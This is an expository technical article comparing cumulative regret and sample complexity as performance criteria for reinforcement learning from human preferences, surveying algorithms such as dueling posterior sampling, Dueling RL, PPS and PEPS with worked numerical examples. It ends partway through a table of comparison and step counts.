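# Regret and sample complexity as performance criteria for reinforcement learning from human preferences

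## Learning from comparisons and two ways to score the learner

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trying them and seeing what happens. In the standard version, the program receives a number called the reward after each decision and tries to collect as much reward as possible. For many tasks, nobody knows how to specify the reward. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) gives the example of generated text, where rating every word on its own is hard and asking people which of two texts they prefer is more realistic. In reinforcement learning from human preferences, the program learns from such choices. Engineers have used this method, often called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), on language models, robots and game-playing programs.

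Theorists who study these learners prove guarantees that an algorithm will perform at least to a stated level on every problem in a given class. Two measures of performance are in general use. Cumulative regret is the total the learner loses while it is learning. Sample complexity is the amount of data the learner needs to produce a nearly optimal way of behaving, regardless of its losses along the way. The two measures can rank the same pair of learners in opposite orders.

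### The decision problem

The usual setting is the finite-horizon Markov decision process (MDP). *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) uses a version with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. At each step the learner sees the current state and picks an action. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the step, the current state and the action. After H steps the episode ends and another begins. For a language model, *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) takes the state to be the text so far and the action to be the next token (a word or piece of a word).

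A trajectory τ = (s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H) is the record of one episode, and R(τ) is the total reward along it. A policy π gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every step and state. Its value V(π) is the average of R(τ) over the trajectories that π would produce, and V⋆ is the value of the best policy, π⋆.

Papers differ in how they define and scale the trajectory reward R(τ). Most define it as a sum of rewards for single steps, but *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) allows any function of the whole trajectory, in which case the best policy may have to remember what happened earlier in the episode. Jin and colleagues let each step earn up to 1, so a value can be as large as H, while *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the best policy has a value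 of at most 1. A loss of 0.1 is therefore a tenth of the whole scale in Xu and colleagues' paper but may be negligible in Jin and colleagues', so comparing their bounds requires checking the scale first.

### What a comparison reveals

In preference-based learning, the reward exists but the learner never observes it. A person says which of two trajectories is better, and this one-bit answer is the learner's only feedback.

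To connect answers with rewards, nearly everyone uses a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from the idea that each item has a positive strength p, and that item 1 beats item 2 with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂). Set each strength to p = e^R, divide top and bottom by the numerator, and only the difference in reward remains:

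P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = σ(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A person is equally likely to pick either of two equally good trajectories. With a difference of 1, the person picks the better trajectory 73% of the time, with a difference of 3 about 95%, and with a difference of 5 more than 99%.

The function σ is the link function, and the logistic curve is one choice. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists a logistic curve with a temperature that sets how noisy the answers are, a noiseless step function under which the better trajectory always wins, and a linear function, which its analysis assumes. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) keeps the logistic curve and adds two parameters for the rater's competence. One controls how deliberately the rater chooses, from pure guessing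 to always picking the trajectory with the higher score. The other controls how well the rater knows the true reward.

The learner gets information about the reward only through the link function, so the accuracy of its reward estimates depends on the link's slope. A small error in the estimated probability of an answer leads to an error in the reward difference of roughly that size divided by the slope at that point. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) uses this relation to explain why many bounds grow exponentially with the size of the reward. The logistic curve is steepest in the middle, where its slope is 1/4, and nearly flat at both ends. At a reward difference of 10, the person picks the worse trajectory about once in 22,000 answers, and at a difference of 11, about once in 60,000. A learner that tries to tell 10 from 11 by repeating the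 comparison therefore needs enough answers to observe these rare mistakes.

The constant κ records the worst case. It is the largest value of 1/σ′(x), the inverse slope, over all reward differences that can occur. With up to 1 unit of reward per step the difference between two trajectories lies between −H and H, and Wu and Sun give κ = 2 + e^H + e^(−H) for the logistic link. That comes to about 5 for H = 1 and about 150 for H = 5. For H = 10 it is a little over 22,028, the same figure that *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (2025) cites as an example of how large κ can get. A straight-line link over differences from −1 to 1 has κ = 2. (*Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) prints κ = 2 for the logistic link as well. That must be a slip, since a slope of at most 1/4 makes κ at least 4.)

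κ turns up under both criteria. It multiplies the regret in Wu and Sun's analysis, and it multiplies the error of the final policy in the bound that Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove. A large κ is bad news for a learner however one scores it.

Comparisons also cannot determine the absolute level of the reward. Adding 5 to the reward of every trajectory leaves every difference unchanged, and therefore the probability of every answer, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the new reward from the old one. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) describes the reward as identifiable only up to an additive constant.

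Xu and colleagues point out that methods such as Q-learning, which keep a running estimate of the reward still to come from each state, generally do not work with comparisons, because comparisons cannot provide an unbiased estimate of that reward. Zhan and colleagues face the same problem when they measure uncertainty. Their data can narrow down the difference in reward between two trajectories but never the reward of either one, so their algorithm always evaluates a policy relative to a reference set of trajectories. The shift does not affect how the learner is scored, because it changes the value of every policy by the same amount and both criteria use only differences between values.

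### Adding up the losses

The suboptimality gap of a policy π is V⋆ − V(π), which is how much worse π does, on average, than the best policy. The gap is a property of the policy, not of any one episode, so a bad policy still has a large gap after a lucky episode.

A learner that plays policies π₁, …, π_K over K episodes has cumulative regret

Regret(K) = [V⋆ − V(π₁)] + [V⋆ − V(π₂)] + … + [V⋆ − V(π_K)].

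The learner cannot compute its regret, which depends on the hidden reward and on the value of a policy it has not yet found. Theorists instead try to prove an upper bound that grows more slowly than K, so that the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. For instance, if regret is at most 10√K, the average loss is at most 1 over the first 100 episodes and at most 0.1 over the first 10,000. Since a comparison needs two trajectories, many learners run two policies per round, and dueling regret counts the losses of both.

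Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) use "regret" in a second sense in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They assume that people judge a segment of a trajectory by how far its actions fall short of optimal decisions, rather than by its sum of rewards, as in the common model. Regret in this sense is part of a hypothesis about how people answer, whereas cumulative regret is a score for the learner.

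### Judging the policy at the end

The other approach lets the learner explore freely, then stop and output one policy. A policy is ε-optimal if its suboptimality gap is at most ε. Under a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, the output policy is ε-optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee allows a failure probability of at most δ because the transitions and the answers are both random, so an unlucky run can mislead any learner.

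Some authors bound the gap of the output policy directly and call it simple regret. Agnihotri and colleagues do this in a Bayesian setting, where the learner starts from a prior distribution over rewards and transitions. Despite the name, simple regret is closer to the PAC guarantee than to cumulative regret, because it measures only the output policy and not what the learner did before.

"PAC" also has more than one meaning. In *Unifying PAC and Regret*, Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) use it for a limit on the number of episodes in which the learner plays a policy with a gap above ε. Their learner doesn't have to stop or output anything. In work on preferences, Xu and colleagues and Kausik and colleagues use it for a guarantee about the policy the learner outputs.

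Sample complexity is the amount of data a learner needs to reliably output a near-optimal policy. Kausik and colleagues write it N(ε, δ), the smallest number of episodes after which the output policy is ε-optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. Xu and colleagues count environment steps and comparisons separately because human answers often cost more than running the system. In their simplest result, which assumes a simulator that can start from any state, the learner needs on the order of H³SA/ε² steps and H²SA/ε² comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving ε therefore quadruples both counts. The step count has an extra factor of H because a single comparison can require two trajectories of up to H steps each.

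Researchers who study regret can also count comparisons separately. Wu and Sun's learner runs two policies in each round and asks for a comparison only if it judges that the answer would be informative enough. They bound both the regret and the number of questions. There is good reason to limit the number of questions, because human feedback is scarce. InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, used only about 30,000 pieces of it, while the model it started from was trained on internet-scale text.

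### Where the data come from

In online learning, the learner picks policies, runs them, asks for comparisons and adjusts as it goes. It also has to decide what to compare. Wu and Sun pair the newest policy with the one from the previous round. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* pairs each new trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy.

A learner with a fixed data set can neither act in the environment nor ask for new comparisons. Zhan and colleagues give it N records, each containing two trajectories and a preference between them. They require the value of the output policy to come within ε of the value of a target policy, which may be the best one. Success depends on coverage, or how well the data represent the target policy's trajectories. Their algorithm accounts for thin data through pessimism, which means choosing the policy with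 the best worst-case value.

Mixed cases between these two differ in what the learner may still collect. Agnihotri and colleagues start from an old set of preferences, possibly from a mediocre rater, then allow K online episodes with fresh comparisons. Pace and colleagues have medicine in mind, where trying out treatments on patients in intensive care could kill them. Their learner has a fixed set of recorded trajectories and may not act, but it can ask an expert for new comparisons, including between trajectories it simulates from its own model of the environment. The new answers improve only its estimate of the reward, so Pace and colleagues ask for ε-optimality only down to the error that the recorded trajectories would leave even if the learner knew the true reward.

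### Two learners over 1,000 episodes

Two online learners face the same problem. Learner A explores for 300 episodes, playing policies with a gap of 1, then switches to the best policy and stays there. Learner B plays the same policy, with a gap of 0.1, in every episode. The example has no randomness, so δ is irrelevant. Each learner outputs the policy it is playing at the end.

After 1,000 episodes, A has a cumulative regret of 300 × 1 = 300 and a final gap of 0. B has a cumulative regret of 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 and a final gap of 0.1. B is the better learner by cumulative regret, with a third of A's total, but only A outputs a policy within ε = 0.05 of optimal.

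The ranking by regret depends on how many episodes are counted. A's regret never exceeds 300, while B's grows by 0.1 per episode, and the two are equal at 3,000 episodes.

| Episodes | Regret of A | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 100 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 300 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 1,000 |

Beyond 3,000 episodes, A always has lower regret. The ranking by sample complexity is no more stable, because it depends on ε in much the same way. For any ε below 0.1, A needs 300 episodes and B never reaches the target. For an ε of 0.1, B meets the target before it has learned anything, while A still needs 300 episodes. Regret depends on the length of the run, and sample complexity depends on the tolerated error. Both numbers come from outside the learning problem and cannot be derived from a theorem.

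Total regret does not distinguish a few serious mistakes from many slight ones. If A had found the best policy after 100 episodes, both learners would have a regret of 100 after 1,000 episodes, although A would have made a hundred serious mistakes and B a thousand slight ones. Dann and colleagues raise this objection with drug treatment in mind, where a few severe complications and many minor side effects can add up to the same total. B also illustrates their criticism of PAC guarantees, which do not require a learner to improve once it meets the required ε. Many algorithms designed for these guarantees do stop learning at that point. If such a learner stays in use, its remaining gap adds the same amount to its regret in every later episode.

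## The case for cumulative regret

Losses during learning matter when they affect someone. People who favour cumulative regret usually have in mind a system that learns from its own users, such as a chatbot or recommender system that asks them which of two answers they prefer. Every poor policy the system tries gives some of those users a poor answer.

Kausik and colleagues distinguish two ways of using human feedback. In the first, engineers collect comparisons once, fit a reward model to them and train a policy against that model. Users never see the policies tried along the way, and Kausik and colleagues consider sample complexity important in this setting. In the second, a company improves a model it has already released by repeatedly collecting a batch of user reactions, fine-tuning the model on them and releasing the result. Here they think regret is the better metric, because users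 should be satisfied while the model is still improving.

A related argument starts from the resources needed to run a policy. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* contrasts its setting with that of methods designed to ask as few questions as possible, which typically assume that the learner can easily run many simulations between questions. In adaptive experiments, or with a robot whose human partner nobody can simulate well, a trial may take as many resources as an answer. The learner must then explore through real trials, and a criterion that ignores them omits much of what learning requires.

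### Counting both options

If the learner runs the policies π¹_t and π²_t in round t, its dueling regret over T rounds is

Dueling regret(T) = the sum over t = 1, …, T of [2V⋆ − V(π¹_t) − V(π²_t)].

Wu and Sun use this form. Kausik and colleagues divide each term by two, so a round adds the average of the two gaps. If the gaps are 0.2 and 0.4, the round adds 0.6 under the first convention and 0.3 under the second. The factor of two never changes how fast regret grows, but it is easy to omit by mistake. Kausik and colleagues define regret with the average but write the sum in one of their proofs. The meaning of T also varies. In the paper on dueling posterior sampling, it counts single steps, and each round takes 2H of them.

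Both policies count towards regret because a company showing its users two options typically wants them to be satisfied with both, and ordinary regret would let one of the two be terrible. Kausik and colleagues offer no evidence for this judgement about users. Someone who reads two drafts and keeps the better one loses only the smaller gap, plus the time spent on the worse draft. The judgement is more convincing when the person has to live through both trajectories, like a patient who tries two treatments one after the other.

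### Why an ordinary low-regret algorithm fails

Many algorithms achieve low regret when the learner receives a numerical score for each episode, so the obvious approach is to reuse one. The pair of policies becomes a single policy in a doubled problem, where each state is a pair of states and each action is a pair of actions. The reward of a doubled episode is R(τ₁) − R(τ₂). A person's comparison of τ₁ with τ₂ is a noisy measurement of this difference, so any algorithm that can learn from such noisy scores can run on the doubled problem.

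Kausik and colleagues prove that the plan fails whenever the available policies are not all equally good. Write V_min for the value of the worst policy and Δ for V⋆ − V_min. The value of a pair in the doubled problem is V(π¹) − V(π²), which is largest when π¹ is the best policy and π² is the worst. The largest value is therefore Δ, and the ordinary regret of the algorithm in the doubled problem is

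Σ [Δ − (V(π¹_t) − V(π²_t))] = Σ [V⋆ − V(π¹_t)] + Σ [V(π²_t) − V_min].

Neither sum on the right can be negative. If the algorithm's guarantee holds, the left side grows more slowly than T, and so must each sum on the right. So π¹ approaches the best policy while π² approaches the worst. The gap of π² in round t is Δ − [V(π²_t) − V_min], and over T rounds these gaps add up to TΔ minus a term that grows more slowly than T. The dueling regret is then TΔ plus a lower-order term, or half of that if one averages, so it grows linearly, which completes the proof.

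Suppose the best policy has value 1, the worst has value 0, and the algorithm's regret in the doubled problem is 200 after 10,000 rounds. The dueling regret is then between 9,800 and 10,200. Playing the worst policy in both places would have given a regret of 20,000, so a very good algorithm has avoided only about half of the largest possible regret.

Someone who only wanted a good policy at the end would consider the same run excellent. The policies in the first position lost at most 200 in total, or 0.02 per round, so one drawn at random from them would probably be close to optimal. The lemma is therefore an objection to the plan only for someone who cares what both users saw.

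Kausik and colleagues also mention a simpler arrangement in which the learner compares each new policy with a fixed base policy π₀ and treats the results as scores. The second option then gets neither worse nor better, so π₀ adds V⋆ − V(π₀) to the summed regret in every round, and the total is again linear unless π₀ is optimal.

### Playing only policies that may be the best

A learner needs a rule that gives both places to serious candidates. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, had already found one for a particular class of rewards. They describe each trajectory by a vector of d known numbers, φ(τ), and assume its reward is φ(τ)·w⋆, with unknown weights w⋆. Answers follow the logistic link. The numbers in φ(τ) can depend on the whole trajectory, so here too the best policy may need memory. Averaging φ(τ) over a policy's trajectories gives a vector φ(π), and the policy's value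 is φ(π)·w⋆.

In the simpler version of their method, the learner is given the transition probabilities, so it can calculate φ(π) for any policy without running it. A round goes as follows.

1. The learner fits the weights to all the answers so far by maximum likelihood.
2. For any two policies it computes a margin u(π, π′), which bounds how far the estimated difference in their values may be from the true one. The margin is large if earlier comparisons carry little information about the direction φ(π) − φ(π′).
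3. It keeps a policy only if, against every other policy, its estimated advantage plus the margin is at least zero.
4. From the policies it has kept, it picks the two with the largest margin between them.
5. It runs both, asks which trajectory the person prefers and updates the margins.

For example, three policies A, B and C might have estimated values of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, with uncertainty margins of 0.5 between A and B, 0.4 between A and C, and 0.6 between B and C. B trails A by 0.2, which is within the margin of 0.5, so the learner keeps it. C trails A by 0.9, which exceeds the margin of 0.4, so it cannot be the best policy and the learner drops it. The learner then compares A with B. A learner designed only to gain information would have compared B with C, the most uncertain pair, and so given someone a policy already known to be worse than A.

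The losses stay small because the learner can lose much in a round only when it is very uncertain about the pair of policies it plays, and comparing that pair reduces the uncertainty. With high probability all the margins hold, in which case the learner never drops π⋆. Suppose it plays π¹ against π². Since the learner kept π¹, the estimated value of π¹ is at most u(π¹, π⋆) below that of π⋆. The estimate may be off by the same margin, so the true gap of π¹ is at most 2u(π¹, π⋆). The learner could have played π¹ against π⋆ but chose π² because u(π¹, π²) was at least as large, so the gap of π¹ is also at most 2u(π¹, π²). The same reasoning applies to π². With d numbers per trajectory, the learner can be uncertain in only d independent directions, so the sum of the margins over T rounds is at most of order √T.

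With the sizes of the vectors and weights held fixed, the theorem gives regret of order κd√T up to logarithmic factors. (The abstract has an extra factor of SH that is not in the theorem.) Apart from κ, this is close to the best possible, since known lower bounds for the single-step linear problem are of order d√T. When the learner must also estimate the transitions, two more terms appear, of order H²√(SAdT) and H^(3/2)·S·√(AdT). Pacchiano and colleagues also show that, for small rewards, summing lost probability of winning instead of lost reward changes the regret by only a constant factor.

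Kausik and colleagues generalize this method to make the failed plan work. They start from any ordinary optimistic algorithm, which keeps a confidence set of transition and reward models that fit the data and plays the policy with the highest value under any of them. Their reduction keeps the confidence set but fits it to reward differences, and it changes how the learner chooses policies. The candidates are the policies that are optimal under at least one model in the set, and the learner plays the two whose difference in value varies most across the models. The reduction needs access to the ordinary algorithm's internals, so it doesn't work with an arbitrary low-regret method treated as a black box.

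The guarantee rests on two conditions. The true model must stay in the confidence set with high probability, and the errors in value from using some other model in the set must add up slowly. Kausik and colleagues also had to rule out that differences of rewards are far harder to learn than rewards. They measure difficulty by the eluder dimension, which is roughly the number of times a new observation can still surprise a learner who has fitted all the earlier ones. For differences it is at most nine times what it is for the rewards themselves (measured at half the tolerance). With one comparison per episode, their dueling regret is of order

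(S√(HA) + √(d_E·d_C))·√T,

where d_E is the eluder dimension of the rewards and d_C is the logarithm of the number of reward functions needed to approximate the whole class. The same confidence sets give a bound of the same order when the learner receives scores. By this measure, having to satisfy two users per round with one-bit answers costs only a constant factor.

But nobody knows how to run these algorithms on any but very small problems. Wu and Sun explain why for the method of Pacchiano and colleagues. Standard planning works backwards from the last step and needs an objective that is a sum of per-step terms. The margin between two policies is not such a sum, so the search for the most uncertain pair would have to go through the policies one by one. Even with 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, there are 5¹⁰⁰ (about 8 × 10⁶⁹) deterministic policies without memory. The reduction of Kausik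 and colleagues searches over policies and models in the same way, and they claim only that it uses data efficiently.

### Drawing candidates at random

Dueling posterior sampling, which came two years before *Dueling RL*, avoids the search by drawing its candidates at random. The learner keeps one probability distribution over the possible transitions and another over the rewards of state-action pairs. In each round it independently draws two complete decision problems from these distributions and finds the best policy for each by ordinary planning. It then runs both policies, gets a comparison and updates the distributions. While the distributions are wide, the two policies tend to differ, which makes the learner explore. As the distributions narrow, the policies converge.

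With comparisons, the learner incurs a loss on each trajectory separately but learns only from the difference between them. Standard proofs for learners that draw their policies this way do not apply here, because they assume that every trajectory contributes in full to what the learner knows. The analysis instead bounds the ratio of the squared expected loss in a round to the information that the round provides about the best policy. Once the transitions are known, this ratio is at most SA/2. The learner can then incur large losses only in rounds that provide a lot of information, and the total information to be gained is finite.

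The result is a regret rate of S√(2AT log A) over T steps, for finite numbers of states (S) and actions (A), rewards that add up over steps and a linear link. The rate is Bayesian, meaning that it averages regret over problems drawn from the prior. The authors believe it was the first regret guarantee for this kind of learning. Every part of a round is easy to compute. However, the rate is asymptotic. It applies once the learner has mostly learned the transitions, and doesn't bound the regret after, say, 1,000 rounds.

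The paper's simulations fill some of that gap. Over 100 runs in each of three small environments, the method clearly outperformed an older preference-based algorithm and came close to one that observes the numerical rewards. In one environment, a mediocre policy is easy to find, but finding a much better one takes persistence. Most versions of the method did better there with slightly noisy answers than with nearly perfect ones, because nearly perfect answers made it harder to leave the mediocre policy.

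Wu and Sun give a polynomial-time algorithm with a finite-time guarantee. They say that no earlier algorithm was both computationally efficient and had sublinear worst-case regret, even for finite numbers of states and actions. They study linear MDPs, where the transition probabilities and rewards are linear in d known features of the state and action. A problem with S states and A actions is a linear MDP with d = SA.

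Their learner estimates the reward weights from past answers and adds random noise to them, with more noise in directions where it is uncertain. It then plans backwards through the episode, adding noise to the estimated values at each step, and plays the policy that looks best. The noise leads the learner to explore, as an explicit margin does for Pacchiano and colleagues, because a policy with an uncertain value will sometimes look better than it is and be tried. But a reward computed from noisy weights is still a sum over steps, so ordinary planning can handle it.

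Because the opponent is always the previous round's policy, every policy plays in two consecutive rounds, and the dueling regret is about twice the regret of a single sequence of policies. The learner chose the opponent before drawing the current noise, so the opponent is independent of that noise, as the proof requires. Wu and Sun also give a practical reason for this choice of opponent. If both trajectories came from the same policy, as in some well-known earlier systems, they would become almost identical once the policy's behavior stopped varying, and comparing them would provide little information.

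If the learner asks for a comparison in practically every round, its regret is at most of order

d³H^(5/2)γ√T + d^(17/2)H^(11/2)γ³,

where γ² is κ plus the square of the largest allowed size of the weights. The growth in T is the best possible, but the other factors are enormous. With 10 states and 5 actions d is 50, and d^(17/2) alone is about 3 × 10¹⁴. Two policies can never lose more than 2H per round between them, so constants aside the theorem promises nothing beyond the obvious until T has passed 10¹⁴. Wu and Sun concede that the dependence on d and H may be loose. Their theorem is good evidence that an efficient algorithm with √T regret exists. It is poor evidence about how much regret to expect from one in practice.

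For nonlinear transitions and rewards, Wu and Sun return to drawing whole problems from a posterior, again with the previous policy as the opponent. Their finite-time bound on the Bayesian regret is of order √T, with additional factors of κ, H² and eluder dimensions for the transitions and the reward differences. The posterior is hard to compute, so in practice people approximate it by refitting the model to resampled data.

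*Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* does not use a model of the environment. Its learner uses Thompson sampling, which means drawing from a posterior, to choose a function that gives the value of each action in each state. It then takes the action with the highest value under that function. The regret bound is of order κH√(dT), times the square root of a term for the size of the function class. Here d is the Bellman eluder dimension, which is related to the eluder dimension and counts how often a candidate function can still turn out to be inconsistent from one step to the next.

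The assumptions are strong. The function class must contain everything the posterior could produce, and looking one step ahead from any member must yield another member. This is harmless for linear functions, but with an arbitrary finite class, T answers can lead to as many as 2^T posteriors, and the size term then grows like T. The bound becomes linear in T and guarantees nothing, as the paper acknowledges. The main analysis also assumes known transitions, though the paper remarks that estimating them from counts would not change the leading term. Sampling from the posterior remains the computational bottleneck, and the approximations people use for it have no guarantee.

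All of these learners can switch policies after every round, but the company in Kausik and colleagues' example waits for a batch of feedback before it changes anything. The same two policies would run throughout each batch and their gaps would keep adding up, so the bounds do not apply directly to that company.

### The price of an answer

Regret is limited as a criterion because it depends on which policies the learner runs but not on how many questions it asks. Two learners that run the same policies have the same regret, even if one asks a million questions and the other asks ten. Dueling posterior sampling and the method of Pacchiano and colleagues ask a question in every round, and regret does not penalize this.

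Wu and Sun make up for this by counting questions separately. To judge whether an answer would be informative enough, their learner computes how much pairs of reward functions drawn from its current distribution disagree, on average, about the difference in reward between the two trajectories. It asks the person only if this disagreement exceeds a threshold c. Estimating the average takes a moderate number of random draws, so the rule requires much less computation than older ones that track every reward function still consistent with the data.

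Skipping a question leaves a small error in place, and the errors add a term of order cT√d to the regret. The number of questions is at most of order d⁴γ⁴/c². Setting c = T^(−β), with β between 0 and 1/2, gives regret that grows like T^(1−β) and a number of questions that grows like T^(2β). For a million rounds, with all other factors left out, the options look like this:

| β | Regret | Questions |
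|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 1/4 | about 31,600 | 1,000 |
| 1/3 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

In every row, the square of the regret times the number of questions is T², so cutting regret by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many questions. A better algorithm could not improve on this tradeoff. Wu and Sun cite a lower bound that Sekhari and colleagues proved for single-step problems, which are a special case of the problems Wu and Sun study. The bound is that any algorithm that guarantees expected regret of order T^(1−β) will, on some problem, need at least on the order of T^(2β) questions.

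The omitted factors also matter here. With d = 50, d⁴ is 6.25 million even before including κ, so in a run of a million rounds the bound allows a question in every round, whatever the threshold. The exchange rate therefore applies only to very long runs.

Still, the answer to the objection is good, because it lets a designer weigh regret and the number of questions on the same scale. If one question counts as much as one unit of regret, the row with β = 1/3 has a total of 20,000. The row with the lowest regret has a total of 1,001,000, about fifty times as much.

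## The case for ε-optimality and sample complexity

A poor policy does no harm if it is never deployed. When engineers train a policy in simulation, or have a language model write drafts that only paid annotators will read, they keep only the final policy. They pay for computing time and annotators' wages, neither of which depends on how good the earlier policies were. Cumulative regret would still penalize the learner for every poor policy it tries, and so discourage experiments that cost nothing extra.

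A PAC guarantee fits this situation better. *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026), which studies learners that see numerical rewards, describes the task as pure exploration because only the policy recommended at the end counts. Such a learner needs rules for exploring, for choosing which policy to recommend, and for stopping. A learner judged by regret doesn't need the last two. The stopping rule matters a good deal when annotators are paid, because it determines how long they have to be paid.

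Xu and colleagues make the economic argument only in passing, when they explain why they count comparisons separately from steps. They are open to regret as a criterion and list finite-time regret guarantees as future work.

Agnihotri and colleagues argue more directly against cumulative regret as a criterion for tuning generative models. To keep regret low, a learner must balance learning against performing well, whereas a learner judged only at the end can spend every episode on learning. They add that people who evaluate such systems usually look at the finished product, not its behavior during training. This is right for a company that trains, tests and then releases a model, but it does not cover the company in Kausik and colleagues' example, which keeps training on its users' reactions after release.

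Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, object that low-regret algorithms need new human answers before each update, so people must be available throughout training and wait between rounds of questions. In practice, most of the labelling for systems such as InstructGPT did not depend on later training steps. The objection applies to asking questions one round at a time, which a learner with a PAC guarantee may also do. But a learner that doesn't have to perform well while it is learning can leave all its questions until the end.

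### Choosing actions from the last step backwards

Xu and colleagues build their algorithms on a simpler problem, the dueling bandit, in which the learner repeatedly picks two of K options and is told which one won. Several known routines solve this problem with a PAC guarantee, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ they return an option that no other option beats with probability above 1/2 + ε. One of them, OPT-Maximize, needs on the order of K log(1/δ)/ε² comparisons.

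A Markov decision process is harder because the value of an action depends on what the learner does afterwards. Preference-based Policy Search (PPS) therefore works backwards from the last step, running a dueling bandit over the available actions at every state. It assumes a simulator that can start from any state. To compare actions a and a′ in a given state, the simulator starts there once with each action, then follows the actions already chosen for the later steps until the episode ends. A person compares the two partial trajectories. Both follow the same policy after the first action, so any systematic difference between them is due to that action. The winner becomes the learner's action for that state.

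The finished policy may be slightly wrong at every step, and these errors add up, so PPS allows an error of only ε/H at each state. The gap of the finished policy is a sum of H terms, one per step. Each term is the loss from taking the finished policy's action at that step instead of the best policy's, and then following the finished policy, averaged over the states that the best policy would visit. Each term is at most ε/H, so the gap is at most ε.

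Suppose there are 20 states, four at each of 5 steps, with 2 actions per state and ε = 0.1. The allowance at each state is 0.1/5 = 0.02. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a dueling bandit with two options and a tolerance of 0.02 takes 2/0.02² = 5,000 comparisons, so 20 states take 100,000. This total is SA(H/ε)², the H²SA/ε² mentioned earlier. The corresponding number of simulator steps, H³SA/ε², is 500,000.

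The argument requires that better policies win more often. Xu and colleagues assume a constant C₀ such that, from any state, a random trajectory from the better policy beats one from the worse policy with probability at least 1/2 plus C₀ times the difference in value. This rules out cycles in which three policies each beat the next, which can occur when people never make mistakes. The number of comparisons scales as 1/C₀², a factor the formulas omit. If transitions are deterministic, trajectory rewards run from 0 to 1 and the link is logistic, C₀ is about 0.23 and the factor is about 19. C₀ plays much the same role here as κ in other bounds.

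OPT-Maximize also needs strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if policy A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. Zhan and colleagues consider this a potentially strong assumption.

### Reaching a state without a simulator

Without a simulator, the learner must reach a state before it can test actions there. Preference-based Exploration and Policy Search (PEPS) also works backwards through the steps. For each state s in step h, it does the following:

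1. It sets up an artificial reward of 1 for reaching s and 0 for everything else.
2. It runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, EULER, on the artificial reward. EULER gradually learns to reach s as often as possible.
3. In each episode it follows EULER's current policy up to step h. If this leads to s, it takes the action that the dueling bandit wants to test, followed by the actions already chosen for the later steps.
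4. Once it has a trajectory for each of the two actions, it asks a person to compare them.
5. After at most N₀ episodes, it adopts the winning action for s and moves on to the next state.

The learner observes the artificial reward, so it can learn to reach states without human feedback. It asks people only what to do after it reaches a state.

This PAC algorithm relies on a regret guarantee to visit states often enough. Let μ(s) be the highest probability with which any policy reaches s. The best policy for the artificial reward would reach s about μ(s)N₀ times in N₀ episodes, and EULER's regret is how many fewer visits it makes. Xu and colleagues chose EULER mainly for its regret guarantee, which ensures at least half of μ(s)N₀ visits if N₀ is large enough. Even this would be too few for states that are very hard to reach, so the proof ignores every state with μ(s) below ε/(2S). There are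 at most S of these, and since no value exceeds 1, mistakes in all of them together lower the policy's value by at most ε/2.

A designer can stop the questions in two ways. In the fixed-accuracy version, the dueling bandit at each state stops once its error is within order ε/H, as in PPS. This version needs

H²SA/ε² comparisons and H³S²A/ε³ + S⁴AH³/ε steps.

Without a simulator, the learner needs more steps but the same number of comparisons, up to constants and logarithms. The ε³ in the step count comes from states that are hard to reach. Even if the learner reaches a state in only a fraction ε/S of the episodes, it must continue until it has made all the comparisons for that state.

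In the open-ended version, the learner uses every visit for comparisons until the N₀ episodes are over. States that are easy to reach end up with more accurate answers than those that are hard to reach, with an error of about ε/√(μ(s)SH). In the example, this is 0.01 for a state that the learner can always reach and 0.1 for one it can reach once in a hundred episodes, while the fixed-accuracy version insists on 0.02 for both. Mistakes in a state that no policy visits often do little damage, so N₀ can be much smaller. This version needs

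HS²A/ε² comparisons and H²S²A/ε² + S⁴AH³/ε steps.

It requires a dueling routine that works without a target accuracy. Xu and colleagues use Beat-the-Mean, which also assumes that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A's margin over C is at most the sum of A's margin over B and B's margin over C. An appendix avoids this assumption with a two-phase variant that first estimates how reachable each state is and then sets a target accuracy for it, so any PAC dueling routine can be used.

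### How many steps a comparison is worth

With 20 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, again without constants and logarithms, the formulas give the following numbers.

| ε | Algorithm | Comparisons | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | PPS, with simulator | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.1 | PEPS, fixed accuracy | 100,000 | 500 million |
| 0.1 | PEPS, open-ended | 400,000 | 402 million |
| 0.01 | PPS, with simulator | 10 million | 50 million |
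| 0.01 | PEPS, fixed accuracy | 10 million | 104 billion |
| 0.01 | PEPS, open-ended | 40 million | 4.2 billion |

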